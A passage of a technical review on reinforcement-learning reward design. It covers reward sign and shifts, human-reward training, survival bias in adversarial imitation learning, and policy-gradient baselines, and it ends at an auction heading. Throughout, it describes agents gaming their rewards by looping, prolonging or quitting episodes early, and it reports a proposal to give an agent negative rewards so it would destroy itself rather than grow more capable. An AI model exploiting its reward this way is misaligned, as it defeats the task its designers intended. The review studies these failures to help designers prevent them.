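Updating every square largely avoids the problem. Suppose the robot's current square has a value of 50, and next to it is an unexplored square with no predicted rewards. The robot could enter that square and come straight back, losing only two steps of rewards. A full update would therefore give entering the square a value of 0.99² × 50, or about 49, and a little punishment for staying put would be enough to make the robot try it. Without that update, the unexplored square's value is still zero, and the trainer has to overcome a difference of 50.

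Knox and Stone found some evidence for this explanation by replaying four recorded training sessions through both kinds of learner. Both learners received the same experiences and rewards, but with local updates, many squares far from the robot's path kept their starting value of zero.

The main experiment doesn't separate the possible causes, though. Knox and Stone assigned trainers at random, so the difference in performance very probably came from the robots, but the robots differed in both the number and location of their updates. The first made 4,800 updates per move, and the second a median of 589. Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much, because even 16 times as many updates would have extended the second robot's exhaustive search by less than two steps. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not test a robot that spread about 589 updates evenly across the grid.

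They also didn't vary the starting values or the balance of positive and negative rewards. The experiment shows that this form of local updating made learning worse, but not how much of that effect came from positive rewards. A direct test would start the estimates in the example above near 50 and change nothing else.

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) rejected high starting values for complex tasks. A robot that tried everything would spend a long time doing things its trainer had already punished, and the trainer might give up. The reward model also keeps changing during training, so raising the values once would do little to encourage exploration under later versions of the model, while raising them again at every step would erase what the robot had learned. In a later article, they were more open to the idea and suggested starting from a rough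 estimate of the average reward, but left testing this to future work.

With local updates, changing the task from episodic to continuing made no clear difference to overall performance in the original grid, but it may have made robots less likely to get worse after early success. Of the robots that found a shortest path during the first five attempts, 7 of 9 later got worse in the episodic version, compared with 4 of 11 in the continuing one. With so few robots, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Knox and Stone suggest that trainers became more generous once the robot did well, which can change the best policy in an episodic task.

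They also converted Mountain Car to a continuing task, using the earlier reward models and an agent that updated only the states it visited. At a discount factor of 0.99, the car reached the top about 153 steps sooner on average than in the episodic version. But performance fell as the discount factor rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9. This happened even though, unlike the grid robots, the agent sometimes acted at random and its reward models came from sessions in which trainers had seen the car reach the top.

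Local updates can also help when the behaviour that earns the most reward is a bad one. In the episodic version of the grid with the pit, more robots reached the water ten times with local updates than with full updates. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker learner was less likely to discover the positive loops. In the continuing version, the same weakness can keep a robot from finding the best route for both itself and the trainer.

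### Using punishment alone

Making every reward negative is a simple way to prevent positive loops. In the original grid, a trainer could teach the robot to reach the water by punishing every move equally, like a step penalty. Knox and Stone suspect that this option partly explains why the episodic version did as well as the continuing one when updates were local.

Knox and Stone nevertheless reject all-negative reward as a general method. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they note that converting all feedback to negative numbers assumes that the agent's task is to reach a goal, so that every ending is a success. They wanted a method that would also work when this isn't true. In Tetris, for example, the game ends when the player loses, so an agent that received −1 for every move would do best by losing as quickly as possible.

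In their later article, Knox and Stone also object that all-negative reward takes away the trainer's power to decide which endings are good. For example, if every step has a reward of −1 and the robot is five steps from the water but two from the pit, it should choose the pit, even though the trainer has given no sign that the pit is good.

The trainer could still correct this by giving an extra punishment of more than 3 for falling in, so negative rewards don't remove all of the trainer's control. But the extra punishment has to outweigh the whole longer walk, and the trainer can give it only after the robot has fallen in. Until then, any ending the robot knows about looks better than carrying on.

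Dropping positive feedback may also lose information. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reviews systems that read feedback from signals such as brain activity. Most of these systems detect only a person's reaction to an error and treat its absence as approval or as no feedback. The review acknowledges that leaving out positive signals could prevent positive loops, but notes that trainers use positive and negative feedback differently, so an agent that receives only one kind may have more trouble learning complex tasks. Totals can also still be positive when a system detects only errors, because if it counts the absence of a reaction as a positive reward, the agent earns reward on every step that nobody objects to.

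Knox and Stone instead recommend a low discount factor or making the task continuing. For practical applications they prefer the low discount factor, because they had not solved the problem with local updates. The bias towards positive feedback remains a concern in newer work on TAMER. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), for example, experiments with making the algorithm more robust to it.

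## Negative totals and agents that quit early

Knox and Stone object that, under all-negative reward, a robot may do better to fall into a nearby pit than to walk to the water. This problem can also arise without a human trainer, whenever the end of an episode stops the rewards, because an agent that expects to lose more than it gains by continuing has a reason to end the episode.

### An idealised agent that can end its own run

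*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this problem in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, so researchers use it mainly for proofs.

The probabilities AIXI gives to everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent never observes anything again, which they call death. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the probability of death is 0.03. A dead agent can't act or collect rewards, so for an agent that maximises its total reward, death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. The designer doesn't have to choose this 0, because it follows from the absence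 of further rewards.

Their main results concern a simpler agent that already knows how its environment works. Suppose one of its actions leads to certain and immediate death, which has a return of 0. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a nonzero return, that return must be positive, so the agent avoids the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, every other action has a negative return, so the agent takes the fatal one.

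For example, suppose an agent can collect 0.2 per step forever. At γ = 0.9 its return is 2, which is better than the 0 it gets by dying. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the return from staying alive falls to −8, and dying becomes the better option. A constant shift normally makes no difference in a task that never ends, but it does here because the reward after death stays at 0. If the designer adds an explicit death state with a reward of −1 per step, dying has a return of −10, and the agent again prefers to stay alive by a margin of 2.

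The proofs don't cover a mix of positive and negative rewards, but the same comparison applies. The agent should choose certain death only if its best return otherwise is below 0.

AIXI itself has to learn how its environment works, and it can never observe its own death. If it starts out considering two environments equally likely, one with a 10% chance of death at every step and an otherwise identical one that is safe, then after surviving 20 steps it is about 89% confident that it is in the safe one. Martin and colleagues prove that the probability AIXI assigns to dying on the course of action it actually follows tends to zero, however dangerous that course is. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal. If all its rewards were negative, that belief could lead it to jump.

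Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety measure. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it could, instead of making itself more intelligent. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, that it would be hard to give it a safe way to self-destruct, and that real agents may behave differently from AIXI.

### Rewards for imitating an expert

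The same problem occurs in practice in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward written by a designer. In GAIL, a method Ho and Ermon published in 2016, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. It estimates the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert, and the agent gets a higher reward when D is higher.

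Two common formulas for this reward are −ln(1 − D), which is always positive, and ln D, which is always negative. A third formula is their sum, ln D − ln(1 − D), which can have either sign.

| D | Positive reward, −ln(1 − D) | Negative reward, ln D | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rank individual choices in the same way. But Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these methods implicitly give a reward of 0 after an episode ends. With the positive reward, every extra step earns something, which gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode, known as survival bias. The negative reward encourages the agent to end the episode early, without doing the task, to avoid further losses.

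The paper illustrates survival bias with a three-state task. The expert moves from the start to a middle state and then to the goal. Suppose the agent goes back from the middle to the start once before finishing, so it makes four moves. The move from the start to the middle makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so its D is 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. The expert never goes back, so D for going back is 0.

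With the positive reward, moving to the middle earns 0.69, going back earns 0 and reaching the goal earns 1.10. Without discounting, the expert's path earns 1.79 and the detour earns 2.48, so the agent gets more reward for the detour than for copying the expert. The expert's path has the higher return only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.73.

Retraining the discriminator as the agent changes doesn't necessarily solve this. If the agent went back 98 times in each episode, the final move would be so rare among its moves that D would rise to 0.99. The reward for finishing would then rise to 4.6, but the agent would already have collected about 68 from the loops, and one more loop would still add 0.69.

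Survival bias can also make an agent look better at imitation than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, whose episodes end when it falls over, with a discriminator fixed at D = 0.5. The robot therefore received a reward of 0.69 at every step and learned nothing from the expert. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

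A simulated robot arm trained with the positive reward never learned to imitate people on tasks where the goal was to finish quickly. The arm had to reach one of three blocks or push one block next to another, and it had 600 demonstrations from people using virtual-reality controllers.

At the beginning of training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy choices from the expert's, so most of the combined rewards are negative. This can lead the agent to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to do this at this stage instead of learning to imitate the expert.

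### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to let the discriminator judge the end of the episode as well. When an episode ends, the agent enters a final state that it never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state from both the expert's and the agent's episodes. If the last step has a reward of r and the final state a reward of e, the return from the last step becomes

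r + γe/(1 − γ).

If the expert's episodes normally end at a goal, the final state resembles one the expert would choose, so ending the episode gets a suitable reward. If the expert rarely falls over, the final state after a fall looks unlike the expert's behaviour. This is the same remedy as Martin and colleagues' explicit death state, except that the designer doesn't have to pick the reward. Kostrikov and colleagues had the agent learn the final state's value one update at a time, because using the formula directly was much less stable. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations.

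Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) support their explanation with a much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, which trained more than 500,000 agents with many combinations of settings. In five of the ten tasks, longer episodes generally meant better behaviour, because an episode ended early if the robot fell over or dropped a pen. The positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks when there was no learned reward for the final state, but this advantage disappeared when there was one. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the learning had come from the bias in the reward and not from imitation.

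The choice of formula still made some difference after this bias was removed. The combined reward did best with demonstrations from trained agents, and the positive reward did best with demonstrations from people. Sign alone doesn't explain that result, since both formulas treated the final state the same way.

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution also has drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that it turns a task that ends into one that never does, and that designers need extra software to add the final state.

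Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) raise a further problem in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*: the final state is the same however the episode ended. Suppose opening any of several doors ends the episode, but only one door is correct. At γ = 0.99, a final-state reward of 0.5 adds 49.5 to the return, whichever door the agent opens. That can easily outweigh the difference in reward between opening the right door and a wrong one.

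Jena and colleagues instead recommend the combined reward, which they call neutral. They compared it with the alternatives in five small grid tasks. In Empty, the agent only had to walk to a goal, and in DoorKey it had to fetch a key and unlock a door on the way. In these two tasks, an episode ended only when the agent succeeded or reached the time limit.

The other three tasks could also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only opening the red one counted as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent had to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one always ended the episode. In DistShift, touching lava ended the episode. The table gives the percentage of successes in 60 test episodes, 20 for each of three trained agents.

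| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Always −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the final state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Combined | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Agents with the positive reward almost never succeeded, and their episodes kept running to the time limit. Agents with a constant penalty solved Empty every time, without any information from the expert, because reaching the goal was the quickest way to stop the penalty. In GoToDoor, agents with the same penalty went to the nearest door. That door should be the red one about a quarter of the time, and Jena and colleagues report a success rate of 25% in training, but 38% in the final tests.

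The 26% success rate with a learned final-state reward also looks like the result of opening any door. But Jena and colleagues used their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method, with a different learning algorithm, so the final state may not be the only cause.

The combined reward did at least as well as the others on every task. Its lead over the negative reward in GoToDoor is small and could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only three trained agents. The negative reward probably did fairly well on the tasks with bad endings because the discriminator could recognise a wrong last step. If D for opening the wrong door is 0.01, that single step has a reward of −4.6, which may outweigh the penalties the agent avoids by stopping.

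Jena and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the combined reward. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives a reward of 1 for each of the expert's moves and 0 for any other move, and the agent is one move from the goal. Finishing earns 1. If the agent instead makes a wrong move, corrects it, and keeps alternating forever, it earns

0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ²),

which is more than 1 if γ is above about 0.618. Now suppose wrong moves have a reward of −1, as they might with the combined reward. Alternating forever then earns

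−1 + γ − γ² + γ³ − … = −1/(1 + γ),

which is always less than 1. Ending the episode with a wrong move earns −1, so quitting is also worse than finishing.

By this argument, finishing earns the most, but an agent won't necessarily learn to finish. Early in training, an agent makes mostly wrong moves, so it may lose less by ending the episode quickly than by carrying on. Kostrikov and colleagues described this early termination. It didn't prevent learning in these five tasks, but it could be more serious in tasks where imitation is harder and quitting is easier.

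The bias disappears if the agent eventually imitates the expert perfectly. The discriminator's best output is then D = 0.5, so the combined reward is 0 on every step and episode length doesn't affect the total.

### Why one success reward may not be enough

Designers who write rewards by hand can run into the same problem if they try to keep totals at or below zero. Suppose each step has a penalty of p, success has a reward of S, reaching the goal takes T steps, and quitting takes k steps. Without discounting, the total is S − pT for finishing and −pk for quitting.

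The total for finishing is at or below zero if

S ≤ pT.

Finishing is better than quitting if

S > p(T − k).

Some value of S always meets both conditions for a single starting point, but episodes often start at different distances from the goal. With p = 1 and k = 1, S must be above 4 and at most 5 for a start 5 steps away, and above 7 and at most 8 for a start 8 steps away, so no single S works for both. If S is 5, the agent quits from the farther start, because finishing totals −3 and quitting totals −1. If S is 8, the agent finishes from both starts, but its total from the nearer one is +3.

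If quitting takes k steps from every start, a suitable success reward S exists only if the distances differ by less than k. For example, if quitting took 4 steps, a success reward of 5 would work for both starts. Changing the step penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies both limits by the same amount.

A similar problem can occur with a single start if the agent hasn't found the best route. With S = 5 in the two-route example, the short route has a total of 0, the long route −3 and quitting −1. The short route is best, but an agent that knows only the long route gets a higher total by quitting.

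A penalty for quitting solves the problem of different starts. If quitting has an extra penalty of F, its total becomes −pk − F, and finishing is better if

S + F > p(T − k).

The penalty F doesn't change the total for finishing, so the designer can keep S low enough for the nearest start and make F high enough for the most distant one. With S = 0 and a start 8 steps away, F has to be more than 7. A penalty of 10 would be enough for any start up to 10 steps away.

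Lowering S from 10 to 0 while raising F from 0 to 10 subtracts 10 from every episode, however it ends. This is the safe change described in the first section, so it doesn't alter which behaviour earns the most.

The penalty can also affect how much risk the agent takes. Suppose, as before, that the short route ends in a ditch half the time, and that falling in has the same penalty as quitting. With S = 0, the short route averages −5 − F/2, so the agent prefers the long route, at −8, if F is above 6. But F has to be above 7 to stop the agent from quitting when it could take the long route, so any penalty that large also makes it avoid the short route. A designer who wants the agent to risk the short route would have to penalise accidents less than deliberate quitting, and the program may not be able to distinguish the two.

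Even if the penalty for quitting is large enough that the best policy is to finish, it may be too small to discourage quitting while the agent is learning. Suppose an untrained agent wanders for 100 steps on average before it reaches the goal. With S = 0 and F = 10, its average total is −100 if it wanders to the goal and −11 if it quits on the first step. On average, the policy-gradient update then favours quitting, even though an agent that took the shortest path would get a higher total by finishing.

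Tabular Q-learning with starting values of zero can avoid this trap if every action always has the same result. With S = 0, its estimates start at or above the true values and never fall below them. From a start 8 steps away, the estimate for the best first step therefore stays at −8 or higher. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate for quitting falls to −11 after one try, so an agent that always chooses the highest estimate won't quit again from that start.

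Discounting limits how large the penalty for quitting has to be. At γ = 0.9, a step penalty of 1 can lower the return by at most 10, even if the agent wanders forever. If quitting takes one step, an extra penalty of 9 makes it at least as bad as wandering forever. At γ = 0.99, the extra penalty would have to be 99. In both cases, the extra penalty replaces the step penalties the agent avoids by quitting, much as in De Asis and colleagues' correction for the end of an episode.

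### How designers choose the sign

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, the researchers themselves had to decide that the rewards for landing an aircraft should be negative, because the judgements the program learned from could not determine the sign. Each judgement specifies only which of two flights is better, and adding the same amount to every flight's score doesn't change which one scores higher.

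If three flights have scores of 5, 3 and 0, for example, scores of 0, −2 and −5 fit the judgements equally well. The program shifts all the scores so that either the worst or the best flight scores 0, then uses the shifted scores to work out rewards for individual steps. The designers also preferred all the rewards to have the same sign because this makes the trade-offs between them easier to understand.

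*Towards automatic setup of 18 MeV electron beamline using machine learning* (Velotti, Goddard and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained with negative rewards to focus an electron beam at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The agent adjusted the currents in five magnets, and a camera recorded the beam's image on a screen. The reward depended mostly on the size of the spot and partly on its intensity. Velotti and colleagues limited both parts to between −1 and 0 because they wanted the agent to use as few steps as possible. An episode ended successfully when the reward reached a target, so the agent could not quickly stop the penalties by producing a poor beam. After training, it usually needed fewer than ten steps.

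They also tried adding a large reward for reaching the target, but it barely changed how much training the agent needed. It was probably unnecessary because, by the inequalities, finishing is already the best option with S = 0 if the agent can't quit early. They used a success reward of 20 in a separate comparison of ways to describe the beam to the agent. Successful episodes of fewer than ten steps then had totals above +10, and the agents still learned.

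The choice of target mattered more. If the target was too easy, the agent didn't learn to focus the beam well, and if it was too hard, training failed. Velotti and colleagues started with a target of −0.5 and moved it 1% closer to zero after each success, until the agent could no longer reach it. They then made the target 10% easier and trained the agent again.

If every episode has a fixed length, the agent can't quit, so a constant shift can affect only how it learns. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, added positive rewards in a setting of this kind. Their agents defended a simulated computer network against an intruder. The original rewards were penalties of 0.1 to 10 for intrusions and for restoring a machine, and 0 if nothing was wrong. Bates and colleagues replaced the 0 with +0.1 or +1, trained 15 agents with each version,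 and scored them all with the original penalties. The average scores over 100 steps were:

| Reward when nothing was wrong | Against an intruder that knew the network | Against an intruder that had to explore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| +0.1 | −15.46 | −17.01 |
| +1 | −15.85 | −17.21 |

Adding positive rewards brought no significant improvement. Bates and colleagues also saw no sign that the agents had learned to exploit the new rewards, for instance by not scanning machines that might be compromised.

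This test changed more than the sign, because it raised the reward for a good step from 0 to +1 but left the penalties unchanged. Originally, penalties of 10 and 0.1 were 10 and 0.1 below the reward for a good step, so the larger gap was 100 times the smaller. After the change, the gaps were 11 and 1.1, so the larger was only 10 times the smaller. The agents therefore had less reason to concentrate on preventing the worst intrusions.

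*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gave agents a reward of 1 when no machine was compromised and 0 otherwise, then added a constant between −1.5 and +0.5 to both rewards. At first, the constant had a significant effect on performance, largely because the learning program limited the combined size of the updates to the policy and the value estimates. At γ = 0.92, a constant of −1.5 lowers the return of a permanently compromised network from 0 to −18.75. Value estimates that start near zero then need large corrections, which leave little room for changes to the policy. Raising the rewards caused the same problem, so the distance from zero mattered as well as the direction.

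Bates and colleagues then separated the two kinds of update and changed some other settings. In the simpler tests, where the agent and the intruder always moved in the same order, almost every agent learned the best possible defence, whatever the constant. In the hardest test, where the order varied and the agent could also set up decoys, the constant of −1.5 did worst, with an average of 5.0 compromised machines against 2.0 to 2.7 for the others. Bates and colleagues conclude that sign is not the main influence on performance. That seems fair, although a large negative shift may still have made the hardest task harder.

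Changing what the reward measured made a much larger difference. Bates and colleagues compared two rewards that were never positive, using a network of ten machines where the intruder always moved first and decoys were available. All 25 agents that received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise learned the best possible defence. None of the 25 that received −1 only if every machine was compromised, and 0 otherwise, learned it. As these agents got better at preventing a complete takeover, they received the penalty less often and had less to learn from.

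## How a baseline decides where learning ends

A baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so most researchers judged it by how much it reduced the variance of the updates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that a long run of poor choices can decide which option an agent ends up with, and that the risk of this can depend on the baseline even when the variance is exactly the same.

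An agent's behaviour is called committal when its updates raise the probability of whatever it has just chosen. This happens more often with a low baseline, because more rewards are above it. With a high baseline, most updates make the latest choice less likely, so the agent keeps trying other options.

### The natural policy gradient

Most of Chung and colleagues' proofs concern the natural policy gradient, a variant of the REINFORCE update. When an agent with a softmax policy draws option A and receives R, this variant changes only that option's score:

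θ(A) changes by α(R − b)/π(A).

Dividing by π(A) makes up for how rarely the agent draws some options. An option the agent draws one time in ten gets a change ten times as large, so an option's probability no longer affects how fast its score moves on average. If the agent could use exact averages instead of single draws, it would learn much faster this way than with the ordinary update.

With single draws, the same correction makes committal updates more dangerous. The ordinary update includes the factor 1 − π(A), so each repeat of a choice adds less as the probability of that choice rises. The natural update adds at least α(R − b) every time, however high the probability is.

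Suppose the two routes have totals of +2 and +5, there is no baseline, the step size is 0.1, and the agent starts with a 90% probability of taking the long route. The chance that it takes only the long route is then:

| Update | First 10 walks | First 100 walks | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Natural | 61% | 57% | 57% |

With the natural update, a long walk adds only 0.22 to the long route's lead, while a short walk would cut the lead by 5. The average update therefore strongly favours the short route, shrinking the lead by 0.3 per walk. But this average includes short walks, and more than half of the agents never take one.

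### Why an agent can choose the worse option forever

Chung and colleagues consider two options with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. They prove that with the natural update, a fixed step size and a fixed baseline below 0, the probability of choosing the worse option forever is above zero (Proposition 1). A baseline of −1, for example, has the same effect as raising the rewards to 2 and 1, so the update reinforces whichever option is chosen.

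To see why, let θ be the better option's score minus the worse option's. The probability p of drawing the better option is then 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is less than e^θ. Each draw of the worse option lowers θ by at least α|b|, so after t such draws in a row

p < e^(θ₀ − α|b|t),

where θ₀ is the starting value. This limit shrinks by a constant factor with every draw. The chance that the agent never draws the better option is the product

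(1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

An infinite product of this kind can be zero, but only if the probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on have an infinite sum. Here their sum is finite, because they shrink so quickly, and the product stays above zero. For an agent that starts out preferring the worse option, Chung and colleagues show that the chance is at least

(1 − e^θ₀) × (1 − e^(θ₀ − α|b|))^(1/(α|b|)).

The formula also works for the two routes. As long as the agent takes only the long route, the short route's total has no effect, so α|b| becomes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. With e^θ₀ = 1/9, the formula gives at least 55%, close to the 57% in the table.

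Chung and colleagues also simulated the two-option task with a baseline of −1, running 100 agents for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. At the smallest step size, 5% of the agents settled on the worse option, compared with 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Agents with larger step sizes also settled sooner, whether on the better option or the worse one.

### Equal variance, different results

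Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem in this task. The better option's reward is then above the baseline and the worse option's is below it, so drawing either option makes the better one more likely. For these rewards, Dayan's formula gives 1 − p as the baseline with the least variance. This also lies between 0 and 1, so we can't tell from its success whether low variance or the direction of the updates matters more.

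To separate the two, Chung and colleagues used the fact that variance depends only on a baseline's distance from the best one, b*. The baselines b* + ε and b* − ε therefore have equal variance. Proposition 2 describes what happens in the two-option task when the agent adds ε to b*:

| ε | Result with the natural update |
|---|---|
| Below −1 | The agent may settle on the worse option |
| Between −1 and 1 | The agent approaches the better option |
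| 1 or more | The agent gets as close as we like to always choosing the better option, but may not stay there |

At ε = −1.5, the baseline is below both rewards, so every draw strengthens the option the agent has just chosen, whereas at ε = +1.5 it is above both, so every draw weakens that option. The noise is the same in both cases, but only the low baseline can trap the agent. Chung and colleagues could not prove what happens at exactly ε = −1, although some simulated agents seemed to get stuck at that value.

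When ε is between −1 and 0, the agent eventually learns to choose the better option, but a single draw of the worse one can undo most of its progress. With ε = −0.5 and a step size of 0.1, one such draw can lower the probability of choosing the better option from 99% to about 42%. With ε = +0.5, the same draw would raise that probability.

The best-known experiment in the paper uses three options, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The agents began with an 88% chance of choosing the option with no reward, 12% for the middle one and 0.6% for the best. Chung and colleagues ran 15 agents with each of four baselines, using the natural update and a step size of 0.025.

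With b* − 1/2, the agents quickly settled on a single option, which in some runs was the middle one, worth 0.7. A few agents also settled on the middle option with b* itself, the baseline with the least variance. With b* + 1/2, all 15 agents ended up at the best option, though some may have taken longer. The policy's current average reward, often called the value baseline, also led all the agents towards the best option, but slowly.

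Repeating the experiment with 40 agents per baseline gave the same pattern. A low baseline did the most harm to agents that already favoured a poor option. When the agents started with equal probabilities, b* and the value baseline both worked very well, while b* − 1/2 still trapped some agents. Smaller step sizes also weakened the effect.

Theorem 1 proves that the failures with b* in a few simulations were not just due to chance. If the agent starts with equal probabilities, b* is about 0.57, which is below the middle option's reward of 0.7, so drawing the middle option makes the agent more likely to draw it again. As the agent repeats it, b* falls towards 0.5. The reward stays well above the baseline, and the agent may never draw anything else.

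A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has a higher variance but leads to the best option with probability 1. At 0.85, the three rewards become +0.15, −0.15 and −0.85, so every draw makes the best option more likely. A baseline of 4 would do the same for the two routes, turning the totals of +2 and +5 into −2 and +1. A designer could get this result by lowering the success reward from 10 to 6, but choosing 6 requires knowing roughly what the two best routes earn. Lowering the reward to 0 would penalise the short route as well.

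### What changes with the ordinary update

Propositions 1 and 2 and Theorem 1 apply only to the natural policy gradient. For the ordinary update, however, Chung and colleagues prove that with two options, bounded rewards and any bounded baseline, the agent converges to the better option. The proof requires step sizes that shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

Later work removed most of these conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that the ordinary update reaches the best option without a baseline, although a baseline speeds up learning by narrowing the range of the rewards. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to any constant step size, and *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends it to some policies whose options share parameters.

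These guarantees give little indication of how long learning will take. With totals of +92 and +95, an agent that starts with a 90% preference for the long route has about a 50% chance of taking only that route for its first 150,000 walks. Few designers would wait that long, although the agent will almost certainly try the short route eventually.

Chung and colleagues saw such delays in their experiments with the ordinary update. With three options and equal starting probabilities, some of the 40 agents with the low baseline had not reached the best option by the end of training, while all the agents with other baselines had.

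In *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks*, Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster (2022) describe a milder case. They trained two agents to label images of handwritten digits, giving a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The agent with the ordinary policy-gradient update learned nothing from its mistakes, because a reward of 0 makes the update zero. A correct guess raised the chosen label's score and lowered the other labels' scores. Because pixel values are never negative, a correct guess on one image could only push each label's score on other images in the same direction.

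For most of its training, this agent didn't use the labels 2, 7 and 8. The other agent, which used a much wider range of labels, was trained with Q-learning. Q-learning compares each reward with an estimate for the chosen label, so it learns from a reward of 0 whenever the estimate is higher. Both agents learned the task in about the same time, so the neglect of three digits was temporary. But Dereventsov and colleagues point out that it would be unacceptable in a system that learns while interacting with people.

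The evidence from tasks with several steps is mixed. Chung and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid with a nearby goal worth 0.8 and a distant one worth 1. With the ordinary update, agents learned faster with low baselines but sometimes settled on the nearer goal. Higher baselines made them more likely to settle on the distant one, until the added noise outweighed the benefit.

Chung and colleagues also built a grid with four rooms, where the agent had to pass through rooms with lesser goals to reach the best goal. With the natural update, subtracting 1 from b* left agents on a policy that reached no goal before time ran out. With the ordinary update, moving the baseline up or down by equal amounts made little difference until the researchers adjusted those amounts to the size of the updates. Agents with high baselines then kept exploring for longer but collected less reward. Chung and colleagues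 acknowledge that they don't fully understand the difference between the two updates.

### How quickly an agent can safely commit

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why the value baseline fixes the natural update. It uses the committal rate, a measure from *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021). If an agent draws the same option forever and the combined probability of all its other options falls in proportion to 1/t^κ, where t is the number of draws, the committal rate is κ.

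The dividing line is a rate of 1. Suppose the chance of drawing something else on draw t is 1/(t + 1). The chance of drawing nothing else in the first T draws is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

which tends to zero, so the agent is certain to try another option at some point. If the chance on draw t is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the product tends to 1/2, and half of all agents never try anything else.

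With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural update has an infinite committal rate, because each draw of an option shrinks the probabilities of the others by a constant factor. If the agent happens to draw a poor option a few times, the updates make that option more likely, which leaves the agent less chance to learn about the others. Mei and colleagues call this a vicious circle.

The value baseline lowers the committal rate to 1. When an agent chooses option A almost every time, the policy's average reward, which the baseline subtracts, is almost equal to A's reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − π(A), where π(A) is the probability of choosing A. Each repeat of A therefore changes the policy less as π(A) approaches 1, much as it does with the ordinary update.

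Suppose the agent in the three-option task chooses the middle option, worth 0.7, on 90% of draws, the worthless one on 9% and the best on 1%. Its average reward is 0.64, so drawing the middle option still strengthens it slightly. Eventually, the agent draws the best option. At a step size of 0.1, that single draw raises the best option's probability from 1% to 27% and the average reward to about 0.735. The middle option is now below average, so each further draw of it weakens it.

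With the value baseline, an agent using the natural update reaches the best option with probability 1, and its expected shortfall decreases in proportion to 1/t. Reduced variance can't explain this, because Mei and colleagues show that the variance of the update grows without limit as the policy approaches a single choice, with or without the baseline.

The proof assumes that the agent knows its policy's true average reward. For noisy rewards, it also uses a step size that depends on the true averages, so the proof doesn't directly cover agents that estimate their baselines. Convergence can also be slow. In a simulation with 20 options and very noisy rewards, the best option averaged 0.97 and the second best 0.95. The agent started with an 88% preference for the second best and needed about 8 million updates to move away from it.

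Another way to break the circle is to let a separate policy choose what the agent tries. Totals above zero then can't trap the agent, because its choices no longer depend on its latest updates. The agent divides each update by the probability that the separate policy gave the chosen option, which keeps the average update correct. Chung and colleagues prove that if the separate policy gives every option a fixed minimum probability, such as 5%, the main policy approaches the best option with any bounded baseline. The minimum can also shrink over time, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t.

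Teaching has been slow to reflect these results. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still describes a baseline as affecting only the variance of the gradient, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) introduces baselines, including the group averages used in training language models, as a way to reduce variance. Both descriptions are correct for a single update from a given policy, but they leave out how that update changes what the agent draws next.

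### Collapse to zero in simulated auctions

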